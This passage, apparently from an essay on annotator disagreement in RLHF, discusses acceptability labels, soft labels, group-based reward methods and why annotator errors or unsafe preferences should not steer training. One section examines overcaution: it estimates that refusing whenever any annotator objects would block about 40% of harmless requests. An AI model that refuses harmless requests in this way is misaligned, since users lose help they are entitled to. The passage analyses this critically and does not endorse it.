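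Chua and colleagues argue that RLHF treats one acceptable answer as the only one, and that forcing people to choose can create a winner where none existed. The 79% is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure shows that people were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they shared a considered view of which responses were valid. Their written reasons are better evidence. For example, participants who accepted a second answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work said that it balanced moral principle with the risk to someone's career.

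The study didn't record which response participants liked best or train a reward model, so it can't show how often people with opposite preferences would accept each other's choice, or whether acceptability labels produce a better chat model. A developer could find out by asking annotators which response in a pair they prefer and whether each one is acceptable. If 60% prefer A, and the other 40% prefer B but accept A, giving everyone A is a reasonable policy. If most of the 40% reject A, the developer has a reason to look for a compromise or ask users what they want.

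### Disagreement that should not steer training

All these methods can preserve annotators' mistakes along with their opinions. Some of the disputes Zhang and colleagues coded involved errors in a response. If two of five annotators miss a dangerous mistake in an answer about ibuprofen, a soft label teaches the reward model that 40% of people prefer the dangerous answer. That may accurately predict what people will choose, but it is a bad guide to which answer a chat model should give.

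Group methods can make this worse. If a fifth of annotators choose the longer response without checking it, MaxMin-RLHF may treat them as a group with a distinct preference and train the chat model to satisfy them. The software detects only a consistent pattern of choices, so a person has to decide whether it reflects a need or a bad habit.

Some sincere views also shouldn't influence a safety rule. Suppose a developer has decided that its chat model must not help people build bombs, and 30% of annotators prefer a response with clear instructions for building one. Their labels might show that the refusal is needlessly rude, but they don't justify giving the instructions 30% of the time or treating those annotators as a badly served group. A written rule lets the developer explain and defend the decision, and annotators can then judge which of several refusals is clearest.

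Zhang and colleagues mention a cautious policy of refusing whenever any annotator thinks the model should, but this can block many harmless requests. If each of ten annotators wrongly objects to 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the policy would refuse about 40% of harmless requests. Evaluations can also penalize refusals. In all 21 of the WildBench disputes about complying or refusing, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the response that complied, so a model that consistently refused such requests would lose marks each time.

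A developer can exclude a view from training without deleting the label. If the developer keeps the original labels with anonymous identifiers, it can later compute a majority vote, a soft label or a separate reward for each group. If the file records only that A won, nobody can later tell that 40% of annotators preferred B.
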